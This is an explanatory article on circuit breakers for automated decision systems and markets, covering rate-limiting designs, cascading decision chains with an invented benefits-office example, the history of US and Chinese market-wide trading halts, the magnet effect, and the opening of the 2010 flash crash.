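# Circuit breakers for automated decision systems: pausing on speed and limiting chains of decisions

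## What a circuit breaker for automated decisions does

A circuit breaker is an electrical switch that opens by itself when more current flows through it than the wiring can safely carry. Unlike a fuse, which needs replacing after one use, a breaker can close again after someone clears the fault. Thomas Edison described an early form in an 1879 patent application, and the small breakers in household panels resemble a design that the Swiss firm Brown, Boveri & Cie patented in 1924.

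The term now also applies to automated decision systems, meaning software that approves claims, places orders, demands repayments or restarts machines without a person deciding each case. In these systems, a circuit breaker is a rule that automatically pauses or slows the system when a measured signal crosses a set limit. The best-known example is the stock exchange rule that halts trading after a steep fall in prices. Programmers also use the term for a pattern in which one service stops calling another that keeps failing. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) uses the same name for a different method, which trains language models to interrupt harmful outputs by altering their internal representations.

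The main argument for such a rule is the speed of automated decisions. A clerk who has misread the regulations might mishandle a few dozen files before a colleague notices, while software with the same mistake can mishandle thousands in that time.

### The parts of a breaker

The household breaker common in Europe has two sensing elements. An electromagnet opens the breaker at once when a very large current flows, as in a short circuit. A metal strip that bends as it warms opens it more slowly when a smaller overload persists. A motor can therefore draw a heavy current briefly as it starts without tripping the breaker. Manufacturers also sell breakers with different tolerances. A type B breaker opens at once at three to five times its rated current, while a type D breaker does so only at ten to twenty times.

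A breaker for decisions involves similar choices. Imagine a benefits office whose software decides 40 claims a minute. (The office and its figures, here and below, are invented.) The designer first chooses a signal, which is the quantity to measure. The number of decisions is the easiest to measure, but it doesn't show whether the decisions are right. The share of claims refused or the amount of money paid out might reveal more. The designer also chooses a window, which is the stretch of time over which the breaker measures the signal, and a limit, which is the value that makes the breaker fire.

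How to set the limit depends on what the breaker protects. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, advises designers to measure a service's capacity by load testing and reject requests above it. That limit is sensible for protecting computers, but it is unrelated to how many wrongly refused claims an office could correct afterwards, which may be a much smaller number.

A breaker's scope is the part of the system it pauses, such as one type of claim, one region or everything. If an electrical breaker disconnects the neutral wire but leaves the live wire connected, the circuit seems dead but can still kill, so electricians use switches that open both together. The benefits office could make a similar mistake by pausing the software that decides claims while the queue that posts the letters keeps running.

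Once triggered, the breaker can slow actions to a permitted rate (a throttle), hold them for a time (a pause), or end the run (a full stop). Its reset rule specifies what condition must be met before a paused system may restart, and who decides that it has been met.

A rate trigger, also called a velocity trigger, fires when activity within a set period exceeds a limit, such as 800 decisions in any ten minutes. A level trigger fires when a quantity reaches a fixed value, such as 70,000 decisions since midnight, however long that takes.

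Rate and level triggers fire automatically. A kill switch stops a system on command, usually from a person, who must first notice that something is wrong. If the office's software starts issuing 400 decisions a minute and an engineer takes half an hour to notice, it will have issued 12,000 decisions before anyone uses the switch. But a person can stop a fault that nobody thought to write a trigger for, which is why factories fit emergency stops to complement automatic guards. Engineers usually wire those stop buttons so that a broken wire halts the machine. Designers of decision systems must similarly choose whether a crash of the counter should halt the decisions, which causes some needless pauses, or let them continue uncounted.

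### Sliding windows and token buckets

The crudest way to count decisions is to reset a counter to zero at the start of each period. Desgats points out in *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains*, an account of the system at the internet company Cloudflare, that spikes get through such a counter. With a limit of 800 per ten-minute period, the benefits office could issue 1,600 decisions in two minutes without triggering the breaker, 800 in the last minute of one period and 800 in the first minute of the next.

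A sliding window has no such boundary because it always covers the last ten minutes. An exact version has to store the time of every action, which takes a lot of storage at Cloudflare's scale, so the company uses an estimate. Desgats gives an example with a limit of 50 requests a minute. A client made 42 requests in the previous minute and has made 18 in the first 15 seconds of the current one. Three quarters of the previous minute is still inside the window, so the estimate is 42 × 0.75 + 18 = 49.5, just under the limit. This assumes the 42 requests were spread evenly over the minute. In a check on 400 million requests from 270,000 sources, the method wrongly passed or blocked 0.003 per cent of them. That figure covers only errors in applying the limit. It is much harder to measure whether the correctly blocked requests came from attackers or customers.

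A sliding window returns permits in the same groups in which they were used, so a burst that uses up the limit blocks further decisions until those permits return. Kahbazi, Balliauw and Anderson give an example in *Rate limiting middleware in ASP.NET Core*, Microsoft's documentation for its web framework. Their window allows 100 requests per 30 seconds and is divided into ten-second segments. Clients use 20 permits in the first segment, and all 20 return together 30 seconds later, when that segment drops out of the window. If the benefits office made all 800 of its allowed decisions within one minute, it could make no more for the next nine.

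A token bucket holds a store of permits that refills at a fixed rate up to a maximum. Each action uses one permit, and an action that finds the store empty has to wait or fail. A chapter of a university networking textbook, *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, works through a bucket that holds four permits and gains one every three milliseconds. Four packets can pass at once, and another four every 12 milliseconds, which is how long the bucket takes to refill. If packets instead arrive one per millisecond, the sixth is the first to fail. The bucket therefore allows a short burst after a quiet period, but a steady pace above the refill rate eventually empties it.

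According to *Diffserv Informal Management Model* (Bernet, 2002), a technical document on managing internet traffic, a bucket that refills at rate R and holds up to B permits lets through at most (R × t) + B in any interval of length t. The document also covers actions of unequal size, which matters if the number of permits the office requires depends on the amount of money at stake. When a large payment comes up and the bucket has some permits but too few, a strict bucket refuses the payment and keeps the permits. A loose bucket lets it through and its permit count goes below zero, so even a tiny payment then has to wait until refills make up the shortfall.

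Designers often use two limits together. The textbook chapter pairs a small bucket, which restrains the peak rate, with a larger, slower one that restrains the average. Kahbazi and colleagues give an example that allows four requests in two seconds and no more than 20 in 30 seconds. A household breaker similarly pairs a magnet with a bending strip. Even combined limits don't guarantee an exact ceiling in practice. AWS warns customers in *Throttle requests to your HTTP APIs for better throughput in API Gateway* that it applies its throttles on a best-effort basis and that they should treat the limits as targets.

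### A fault in the benefits office

Suppose the office's breaker trips when the software issues more than 800 decisions in any ten minutes. The software normally issues 40 a minute, so the ten-minute window holds 400. A fault then raises the rate to 400 a minute. Each minute adds 400 decisions to the window while 40 old ones drop out, so after t minutes the count is 400 + 360t. The count passes 800 after 400/360 minutes, or about 1.1. By then the software has issued about 444 decisions since the fault began.

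The stop delay is the time between the trigger firing and the last action taking effect. An electrical breaker has one too, because current typically keeps jumping the gap between the contacts for 30 to 150 milliseconds. In the office, the delay occurs because some payments are already on their way to the bank and some letters are already at the printer. If it lasts one minute, another 400 decisions go out, bringing the total since the fault began to about 844.

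The same sum for other speeds gives the following, again with a stop delay of one minute:

| Decisions per minute during the fault | Minutes until the trigger fires | Decisions by then | Decisions including the stop delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | never | no limit | no limit |
| 100 | 6.7 | 667 | 767 |
| 400 | 1.1 | 444 | 844 |
| 4,000 | 0.1 | 404 | 4,404 |

At 4,000 a minute, the trigger fires within about six seconds, and nine tenths of the damage happens afterwards. Tightening the limit would therefore hardly help, but the damage could be reduced by shortening the delay after the trigger, for instance by holding every letter for five minutes before it leaves the building.

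The top row shows a missed trip, in which harmful activity never crosses the limit. At 60 decisions a minute, the window never holds more than 600, so the fault can run all day and issue 86,400 decisions, compared with 57,600 on an ordinary day. A fault that gets every claim wrong but leaves the pace at 40 a minute never trips the breaker either. No choice of window or limit would change that, so the designer would need a signal other than pace.

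A level trigger set at 70,000 decisions since midnight would take more than 19 hours to catch the 60-a-minute fault. It would take almost three hours to catch a fault at 400 a minute, which the rate trigger would catch in about a minute.

A token bucket handles the slow fault better. With 50 new permits a minute and a store of 300, it can pass at most the same 800 decisions in ten minutes. The fault at 400 a minute empties the store in about 51 seconds. The fault at 60 a minute uses ten more permits a minute than the bucket gains, so it empties the store after half an hour and 1,800 decisions. However, legitimate work cannot run above 50 a minute for long either, whereas the sliding window allows 80 a minute indefinitely. If an empty bucket only slows the software rather than stopping it, the faulty decisions continue at 50 a minute, or 72,000 a day.

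Legitimate activity can also trip the breaker, which is called a false trip. A common cause is a backlog. Suppose the office's computers are down for an hour for maintenance and 2,400 claims are waiting when they return. If healthy software clears them at 400 a minute, the breaker trips after two minutes. A higher limit would prevent this false trip but let more faulty decisions through when the software does malfunction. Throttling the software to 80 claims a minute during the restart prevents it without changing the limit, but clearing the queue then takes an hour.

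The reset rule can undo the breaker's other protections. If the breaker restarts the software automatically after a ten-minute pause, the 400-a-minute fault may still be in place. The window is then empty, so 800 decisions go out in the two minutes before the trigger fires, and 400 more go out during the stop delay. Each 13-minute cycle releases 1,200 faulty decisions, or about 133,000 a day, which is more than the slow fault released without ever tripping the breaker. An automatic restart suits faults that clear up by themselves. For other faults, somebody has to find the cause before the system runs again.

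### When one decision sets off others

In a chain of decisions, the output of one decision triggers the next. For example, a refused claim might trigger reviews of the household's other claims, each review might trigger a recalculation, and each recalculation might trigger a demand for repayment. The fan-out is the number of further decisions that one decision triggers directly, and the depth is the number of successive links in the chain.

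With a fan-out of 3, the first decision triggers 3 others, which trigger 9, followed by 27, 81 and 243. The chain contains 364 decisions at depth 5 and 1,093 at depth 6. For a fan-out b other than 1 and a depth d, the total is (b^(d+1) − 1)/(b − 1). In this example, about two thirds of the decisions are at the last level, so setting the depth limit one level too high roughly triples the total.

Fan-out is rarely so regular. If each decision triggers b others on average, a chain that starts with one decision has an expected b decisions in the next link, b² in the one after, and so on. When b is below 1, the expected total for the whole chain is 1/(1 − b), which is 2 decisions when b is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9, and 100 when it is 0.99. When b is 1 or more, the expected total is infinite. Mathematicians call this a branching process and have used it to model how surnames die out and how neutrons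 multiply in a reactor.

The average is a poor guide to any single chain. If the number of further decisions each decision sets off follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent chance events, then at b = 0.9 about 41 per cent of chains end with the first decision. Yet the standard deviation of the total is 30, three times the mean. A sample of a few dozen chains would contain mostly short ones. When b is near 1, a small change in it also has a large effect on the expected total, which doubles as b rises from 0.9 to 0.95.

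A cap on depth prevents endless loops, but it doesn't limit how many decisions each decision can trigger. With a fan-out of 10, a chain that stops at depth 5 still contains 111,111 decisions. A cap on fan-out alone doesn't prevent loops. Even if each decision can trigger only one other, decision A can trigger B, and B can trigger A again, for as long as the machine is running. Using both caps limits the size of each chain, but not the number of chains. If all 40 claims that the office decides in a minute started chains with a fan-out of 3 and a depth of 5, those chains would contain 14,560 decisions in total.

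A budget caps the total number, cost or effect of the actions in one task or period, whatever the shape of the chain. It doesn't limit the pace, so a system can use the whole budget in a second. The budget may also run out at an awkward point. A budget of 1,000 decisions would halt the depth-6 chain with 93 outstanding, and those might be the ones that withdraw demands sent in error. If the budget counts decisions, a reminder letter counts as much as the suspension of a family's benefits. If it applies to each task, and a decision can open new tasks with their own budgets, the overall total has no cap.

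Adding a rate trigger closes only some of these gaps. Suppose each link in a chain takes a minute, a window normally holds 400 decisions, and the breaker is set to fire at 800. A chain of fan-out 3 and depth 5 adds at most 364 decisions, so it would not fire the breaker, but two such chains at once would. Depth limits and whole-chain budgets also need more bookkeeping than a simple rate count, because each decision has to carry a record of its chain and its place in it. That record can be lost where a chain passes through an overnight batch file, another organisation's software or a clerk who retypes a figure, and the system then counts the next decision as the first in a chain.

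## Market-wide trading halts in the United States and China

A market-wide trading halt stops trading in all the shares on a country's exchanges at once, and normally in the futures and options based on them. The United States adopted such halts in 1988. One difficulty is that traders know exactly how far the market must fall to trigger a halt, and may act differently because of it. The invented benefits office did not have this problem, because a claim waiting in a queue does not react to the limit on the software that will decide it.

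### The crash of 1987 and the Brady report

The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by 31 per cent between the close of trading on Tuesday 13 October 1987 and the close on Monday 19 October. It fell by 508 points, or 22.6 per cent, on the Monday alone. President Reagan appointed a task force under the banker Nicholas Brady to find out why. The task force delivered its findings the following January in a report that soon became known as the Brady report (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988).

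Much of the selling had followed a formula. Several large institutions used a strategy called portfolio insurance, selling more shares or stock index futures the further prices fell. (A stock index future is a contract whose value depends on the level of an index at a later date.) Each round of sales lowered prices, which triggered another round. Other firms expected these sales and sold ahead of them. On 19 October, three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares, and three sold the equivalent of $2.8 billion in futures. The selling in futures spread to shares through index arbitrage, in which traders buy whichever of the two is cheaper and sell the other.

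The markets could not handle so many orders. The New York Stock Exchange's electronic order system clogged, communication lines jammed, and some of the dealers whose job was to keep buying and selling responded poorly. By the middle of the next day, trading had stopped in many individual shares, and several futures and options exchanges had suspended trading without coordinating. The task force regarded these breakdowns as a kind of circuit breaker and argued that planned halts would be better than "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure".

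The task force saw three uses for a planned pause. First, firms would have time to settle what they owed one another and confirm that everyone was solvent. Second, traders would have time to think, and exchanges could publicise the surplus of sell orders to attract buyers looking for bargains. Third, long before any crash, a halt written into the rules would make it harder to build a strategy on the assumption that huge amounts could be sold in a short time. Portfolio insurers had made that assumption, which the task force called an illusion of liquidity (liquidity is the ease with which people can trade without moving the price).

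These aims did not include stopping prices from falling. When the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, approved the first halts in October 1988, it likewise noted that the exchanges were not trying to keep markets from reaching new price levels. A further fall after a halt therefore does not prove that the halt failed. The task force also accepted that halts have drawbacks. They can trap investors who want to get out, and they interrupt hedging, meaning trades that offset a risk someone already holds.

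The task force wanted one halt to cover shares, futures and options together, because the events of 19 October had shown that a stoppage in only one of them could push prices down further. The clogged order system had made index arbitrage impossible. This held back computerised selling, but it also removed important buyers of futures. Futures fell well below the value of the shares, and that gap put more downward pressure on share prices.

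### Limits in points and the halts of October 1997

The 1988 rule stopped trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points below its previous close (about 12 per cent at the time), and for two hours if it fell 400 points (about 19 per cent). Alan Greenspan, chairman of the Federal Reserve and a member of the group that had proposed the rule, hoped it would never be used, the Los Angeles Times reported in *‘Circuit Breaker’ Proposed to Limit Markets’ Volatility*.

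The exchanges had fixed the limits in points, and the Dow then rose for years. By July 1996 the 250-point limit amounted to a fall of only 4.5 per cent, according to a staff report of the President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998). The exchanges halved the length of the halts that year. Early in 1997, after regulators urged them to, they raised the limits to 350 and 550 points.

The rule stopped trading for the first time on Monday 27 October 1997. At 2:36 p.m. the Dow was down 350 points, or 4.54 per cent, and trading in shares, options and index futures stopped for 30 minutes. Trading resumed at 3:06, and by 3:30 the index was down 550 points, which required a one-hour halt. Only half an hour of the normal session remained, so the market closed for the day, down 7.18 per cent. The next morning the Dow fell another 2.6 per cent by 10:06, then recovered to finish 4.7 per cent up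 on record volume.

The Working Group's staff concluded that neither halt had been necessary. Brokers had enough cash, order systems had no backlog, and most traders spent the half hour waiting. Once trading resumed, half the S&P 500 shares listed in New York were open within two minutes and nine tenths within seven. On an ordinary morning four days earlier, reaching those levels had taken six and 14 minutes. The Dow had fallen by at least 4.5 per cent on 11 previous days since 1945. By the regulators' account, these were false trips, and the cause was a limit that had lost most of its original size relative to the index. A limit of 12 per cent of the previous close would have been about 926 points, far more than the market lost that day.

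Closing the market early also carried risks. Fund managers value their holdings at closing prices, and many traders plan to complete transactions at the end of the day. The staff warned that firms might have suffered severe losses if the market had closed early on a day when large numbers of options expired. In April 1998 the exchanges therefore moved to limits of 10, 20 and 30 per cent, which they converted into points each quarter. A 10 per cent fall stopped trading for an hour if it happened before 2 p.m., and for half an hour if it happened between 2 and 2:30. After 2:30 it did not stop trading, so that the day could end normally.

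Two lesser-known rules of the New York Stock Exchange had drifted even further. One, the collar, restricted index arbitrage. After the Dow had fallen 50 points from its previous close, arbitrageurs could sell shares only if the latest change in the price had been upwards, and after a 50-point rise they could buy only if it had been downwards. Fifty points was about 2.5 per cent of the Dow when the exchange proposed the rule in 1988 but well under 1 per cent in 1997. The collar had taken effect once or twice a month in its early years, but by the time of the report it took effect more than once per trading day on average. Two of the studies that the staff reviewed used large amounts of data and found only weak to moderate effects on volatility, the size of price swings. One of them estimated that the collar cut index arbitrage by as much as two thirds.

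The other rule, the sidecar, diverted computerised orders for baskets of shares into a separate file for five minutes when S&P 500 futures fell by 12 points. If the orders in the file had a large enough imbalance between buyers and sellers of a share, the exchange had to halt trading in that share. The sidecar operated 37 times in 1997 alone, and it had never revealed an imbalance that justified a halt. The staff recommended that the exchange either abolish both rules or raise their limits substantially.

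### The present rule and the halts of March 2020

A brief crash in May 2010 did not trigger a market-wide halt, and in 2012 the SEC approved tighter limits as a pilot. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) describes the rule, which measures falls in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, from the previous day's close. If the index falls 7 per cent between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m., all trading stops for 15 minutes. If the fall later reaches 13 per cent within the same hours, trading stops for another 15 minutes. A fall of 20 per cent at any time ends trading for the day.

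| Year of change | Fall from the previous close | Length of halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 or 400 Dow points | 1 hour or 2 hours |
| 1996 | 250 or 400 Dow points | 30 minutes or 1 hour |
| 1997 | 350 or 550 Dow points | 30 minutes or 1 hour |
| 1998 | 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the Dow | 1 hour, 2 hours or the rest of the day, with different terms in the afternoon |
| 2012 (approved) | 7, 13 or 20 per cent of the S&P 500 | 15 minutes, 15 minutes or the rest of the day |

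This is a level trigger, so a 7 per cent drop has the same result whether it takes two minutes or five hours. The starting point also resets every evening, so a crash spread over several days can pass without a halt. On 3 and 4 April 2025 the S&P 500 fell by 4.8 and 6.0 per cent, a combined loss of 10.5 per cent, without triggering a halt. In 1987 the present rule would not have stopped trading until 19 October, although the Dow had lost about 10 per cent over the previous three sessions.

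Trading restarts automatically after 15 minutes, whatever the state of the market, and nobody has to certify that the cause of the fall has gone. The exchanges allow the 7 and 13 per cent limits to stop trading only once each per day, to reduce the kind of repeated stopping and restarting that an automatic restart caused in the benefits office.

For more than 22 years after October 1997, no fall was large enough to trigger a halt. Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions* recounts how four halts then came within ten days as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. Each was triggered at the 7 per cent limit and lasted 15 minutes.

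| Date in 2020 | Start of the halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | down 7.6 per cent |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | down 9.5 per cent |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | down 12.0 per cent |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | down 5.2 per cent |

On the first three days, the market closed lower than where trading had halted. On 18 March it recovered part of its loss by the close. It did not reach the 13 per cent limit on any of these days.

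Over shorter periods, markets look calmer after halts. Researchers at the World Federation of Exchanges, the trade body for stock exchanges, examined trades and quotes from within each day and found that, on average, returns steadied after trading resumed, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative. They studied shares near the cut-off for membership of the S&P 500, according to Global Trading. The main weakness of comparing a market before and after a halt is that it might have steadied anyway, since extreme price swings rarely last. The federation also represents the businesses that operate the halts. Its researchers did report a drawback, which was that the firms that normally offer to buy and sell became more reluctant to do so after these halts than after pauses in single shares, according to the Jamaica Observer's *The World Federation of Exchanges finds circuit breakers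 effective*.

The halts also exposed a stop delay at options exchanges, which were slow to act on the messages announcing a halt and later changed their systems, according to the SEC's summary of the proposed rule. At the SEC's request, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, studied the March events and submitted the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). The pilot became permanent a year later through the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022). The New York Stock Exchange must now take part in all industry-wide tests of the halts. After any actual halt, it and the other exchanges must send the SEC an analysis with recommendations.

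### China's breaker of January 2016

Chinese share prices swung sharply in 2015, and the China Securities Regulatory Commission responded with a market-wide breaker that took effect in January 2016. It was triggered by falls in the CSI 300, an index of 300 major shares listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. A fall of 5 per cent from the previous close stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7 per cent stopped it for the rest of the day.

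On Monday 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index reached the 5 per cent limit at about 1:12 p.m. Trading resumed at about 1:27. Seven minutes later the index was down 7 per cent and the market closed, almost an hour and a half early. On Thursday 7 January the index reached the 5 per cent limit at about 9:42 a.m., 12 minutes after the opening. Trading resumed at about 9:57 and ended within about two minutes, when the index reached the 7 per cent limit. Chen and colleagues note that the whole session lasted half an hour. Because of the pause, investors could trade for only about 15 minutes of it. The commission suspended the rule the same day, its fourth day in operation.

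China's two limits, 5 and 7 per cent, were very close together. In the United States, prices would have to fall another six percentage points after the 7 per cent halt to cause a second one, which would also last 15 minutes. A Chinese investor who returned after the 5 per cent halt was two points away from being unable to sell until the next day. Individual Chinese shares also had daily price limits, 10 per cent in either direction for ordinary shares, so the index could not have fallen much more than 10 per cent even without the market-wide halts.

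These events don't prove that the breaker caused the falls, because the CSI 300 kept dropping after the commission withdrew the rule and lost about a fifth of its value over the month. But prices reached the 7 per cent limit quickly, once in seven minutes and once in about two, which revived an old suspicion that the prospect of a trading halt can speed up selling.

### The magnet effect in theory

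Traders who expect a halt may act early and so bring it closer, which economists call the magnet effect. Merton Miller suggested in 1989 that traders would rush to sell near a limit if they feared being unable to close their positions, and Avanidhar Subrahmanyam modeled the idea in 1994. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a more detailed model. Its 2017 working paper version had already explained how the effect could arise without panic or a shortage of information.

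The model covers one trading day. A single share stands for the whole market and pays one dividend at the end of the day. News arrives continuously and moves the expected size of that dividend up or down at random. Two groups of investors see the same news but disagree about how fast the dividend will grow. Both want to maximise the expected logarithm of their final wealth, so neither will accept any risk of ending with nothing. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more of the market than they could with their own money.

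Without a breaker, the price lies between what the two groups think the share is worth. If the optimists own a fraction w of all wealth and would value the share at A on their own, and the pessimists would value it at B, the price S satisfies

1/S = w/A + (1 − w)/B.

The richer group therefore has more influence on the price. In the working paper's calculations, the optimists borrow more to buy more shares as bad news lowers the price, because they expect a higher return from the cheaper shares and because the pessimists, who have bet against the share, have more to lend. The optimists can borrow this much safely because they can trade at any moment, which lets them reduce their debt before their losses exceed their wealth.

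A halt that lasts until the end of the day removes this protection. If the expected dividend kept falling while the market was shut, a borrower could not sell and might be unable to repay, so no optimist is willing to be in debt when the halt begins. The pessimists in the model can lend only to the optimists, so they must now put all their own wealth into shares. They will do that only at a price they consider fair, so the price when the halt begins must equal their valuation, even if they own only a tenth of the wealth.

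The working paper gives an example in which the optimists own 90 per cent of all wealth and the market closes after a 5 per cent fall. The expected dividend has a volatility of 3 per cent a day, and the pessimists expect it to grow two percentage points a day more slowly than the optimists do. With three quarters of the day left, the pessimists therefore value the share about 1.5 per cent lower. Without a breaker, this would hardly affect the price, because the optimists own most of the wealth. With a breaker, the price has to fall from near the optimists' valuation to the pessimists' as the limit approaches. With three quarters of the day left, it can be as much as 1.2 per cent lower than it would be after the same news in a market without a breaker. With only a quarter of the day left, it is at most 0.3 per cent lower, because the two groups' valuations are closer together by then.

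This extra slide adds to the direct effect of the bad news, so each piece of news moves the price more. Daily volatility at the limit reaches 6 per cent early in the session and 4.5 per cent late in it, compared with at most a little over 3 per cent without a breaker. The optimists see volatility rising and begin to reduce their borrowing before the limit, which lowers the price further. According to the 2024 paper, trading activity jumps as the limit approaches and returns become negatively skewed, meaning that sharp falls become more likely than equally sharp rises. This is probably partly because a fall moves the market into the range where news has the largest effect, while a rise moves it out.

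The test for a magnet effect compares the chance that the price reaches the limit within a given time in markets with and without a breaker. When the price is far above the limit, the two chances are almost equal. As the price gets closer, the breaker raises the chance of reaching the limit, until the price is so close that it would almost certainly get there anyway. Regulators introducing their first breaker have price records only from a market without one, so they will expect too few halts and may set the limit too tight.

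In the model, a breaker also makes very large gaps between the day's highest and lowest prices less common by ending trading, although it makes medium-sized gaps more common.

Whether a halt leaves people better or worse off depends on why they trade. Some trades pass a risk to someone more willing to bear it, and a halt that prevents them makes both sides worse off. Other trades are bets on a mistaken belief, and people who make them lose money on average, so a halt protects them from further losses. The 2024 paper concludes that a halt can raise or lower overall welfare, depending on which motive matters more.

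The model leaves out the main benefits that the Brady task force expected from a pause, which were time to check whether trading partners are solvent and time to absorb confusing news. It is therefore better suited to measuring the harm from halts than to weighing that harm against the benefits. It also assumes that a halt closes the market for the rest of the day. The incentive to sell early should be much weaker before a 15-minute halt and strongest when the next limit would end trading for the day, as the 7 per cent limit in China and the 550-point limit on the afternoon of 27 October 1997 both did.

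### Other kinds of trigger

Lera, Sornette and Ulmann (2024) raise the same concern using a different model in *Price dynamics with circuit breakers*. In their model, investors estimate the probability that trading will stop before the session ends. That estimate affects the price, and the new price changes the estimate. They solved the equations partly with approximate formulas and partly by computer, and found that volatility rises before the halt and that the existence of the limit alone draws the price toward it.

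They then replaced the price limit with a limit on volatility, so that trading stops once the price swings by more than a specified amount. This reduced the extra volatility, probably because investors no longer face one known price at which they expect trading to stop, though they could still try to anticipate a halt when the market becomes turbulent. A volatility limit resembles a rate trigger, so a slow, orderly slide could continue to any depth without a halt. The authors present the design as a first step, and their support for it comes from calculations.

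Based on a 1992 model, Ananth Madhavan recommended switching a troubled market to periodic auctions instead of halting trading, because a market that has shut completely produces no new information and may struggle to restart. In a periodic auction, the exchange collects orders for a while and then executes them together at a single price. Auctions might also weaken the magnet effect, because investors who expect they can sell at the next auction have less reason to hurry. Madhavan also suggested tying the trigger to recent trading volume and to the spread, which is the gap between the highest price buyers offer and the lowest price sellers will accept.

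### Do traders rush or hold back?

The Working Group's staff looked for a magnet effect before the two trading halts of 27 October 1997 and reached different conclusions about them. They saw no clear effect before the halt at 2:36 p.m. The Dow came within seven points of the 350-point limit at 1:59 p.m. but then rose about 70 points over the next 11 minutes, and trading volume did not increase noticeably just before the halt.

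The fall to the 550-point limit was much faster. S&P 500 shares lost 0.10 per cent a minute between 3:06 and 3:30, compared with 0.03 per cent in the hour and a half before the earlier halt and 0.01 per cent during the morning. Spreads were about 50 per cent wider than on the ordinary day used for comparison. The staff thought that fear of an early close might have sped up the decline. But the steepest one-minute falls came at around 3:12, 3:14 and 3:24, and the pace eased just before 3:30, when any such magnet effect should have been strongest. The staff declined to draw a firm conclusion from a single afternoon.

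The model would predict this difference between the two halts, since only the 550-point limit could end trading for the day. But an ordinary loss of confidence would produce much the same pattern, because prices had already fallen 4.5 per cent by the time trading resumed.

The World Federation of Exchanges found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading immediately before the March 2020 halts, which is evidence against a rush to sell. However, the halts provide limited evidence because the one on 16 March began as soon as the market opened, and those on 9 and 12 March began within about five minutes of opening. Only 18 March had a long stretch of normal trading in which investors could have watched the limit approach. The empirical analysis in the 2024 paper by Chen and colleagues, by contrast, supports their model's predictions of higher volatility, more negative skew and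 heavier trading near the limit. The two findings may be compatible, since many investors can reduce their holdings as a limit approaches without placing aggressive orders just before the halt.

Daily price limits on single shares provide far more cases. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets*, studied all A-shares (ordinary domestic shares) on the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges from 2000 to 2011. For each day on which a share reached its limit, they took every trade from the opening to that moment. They estimated how the chance of the next trade moving the price towards the limit depended on factors such as the size and direction of earlier trades and the movement of the wider market. They found a cooling-off effect, in which such moves became less likely as the price neared the limit, rather than a magnet effect, in which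 they would become more likely. The cooling-off effect was stronger for falls than for rises and differed little between rising and falling markets.

Over the last 16 trades before a share reached its price limit, price moves first grew and then shrank. In rising markets, shares heading for the lower limit fell by an average of 0.059 per cent in the 16th-last trade, 0.085 per cent in the 12th-last and 0.063 per cent in the last. Trades also became smaller. The paper suggests this might mean that more small investors were rushing in, so not every sign was that people were holding back from trading.

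The study is a weak guide to market-wide halts for two reasons. It covers only days on which a share reached its limit, leaving out days when the price came close and turned back. It also concerns a price limit, under which investors can still trade the share within the limit and can usually raise money by selling other shares. A market-wide halt prevents both. Results from elsewhere also differ. Wan and colleagues cite work on the Tehran exchange in which institutional investors contributed more to a magnet effect than other investors did. The New York Stock Exchange reported in 1991 that its collar had no magnet effect, although volatility rose as the market neared the 50-point limit.

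In *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*, Sifat and Mohamad (2020) found similar disagreement across the literature. They attribute part of it to differences between exchanges, some of which halt trading while others limit prices or do both. Data are another cause, because many early studies used one price per day, which cannot show whether traders hurried during the last few minutes before a limit. Even detailed trade records don't show why people sold, since an investor trying to beat a halt and one reacting to bad news may place identical orders.

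Market-wide halts are also rare. The United States had six between 1988 and the end of 2020, and China had four in 2016. Those ten halts took place on only seven days, all during severe falls, and there was no identical market without a breaker to compare them with. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observes that this is why so much of the research relies on theory. Days on which a market approaches its limit and recovers could provide more evidence, because the model predicts unusual volatility on those days too. A study restricted to actual halts would miss it.

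## The 2010 flash crash and trading pauses triggered by fast price moves

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour, in what became known as the flash crash. At its lowest, the Dow was almost 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent, below the previous day's close, which was too small a fall to trigger a market-wide halt. But one heavily traded futures contract paused for five seconds under a separate rule of its exchange, and its price began to recover almost at once. Pauses of this kind, which respond to fast moves in a single share or contract, have since become far more common than market-wide halts.

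### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The contract was the E-mini, a future on the S&P 500 that trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). The main official account of the crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint staff report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures.

Worries about European government debt had unsettled markets all day on 6 May. By 2:30 p.m. the Dow was down about 2.5 per cent, and buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had shrunk from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and sold all the contracts in about 20 minutes.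 In an earlier sale of similar size, the company had needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, using a combination of manual trading and programs that also considered price and time.

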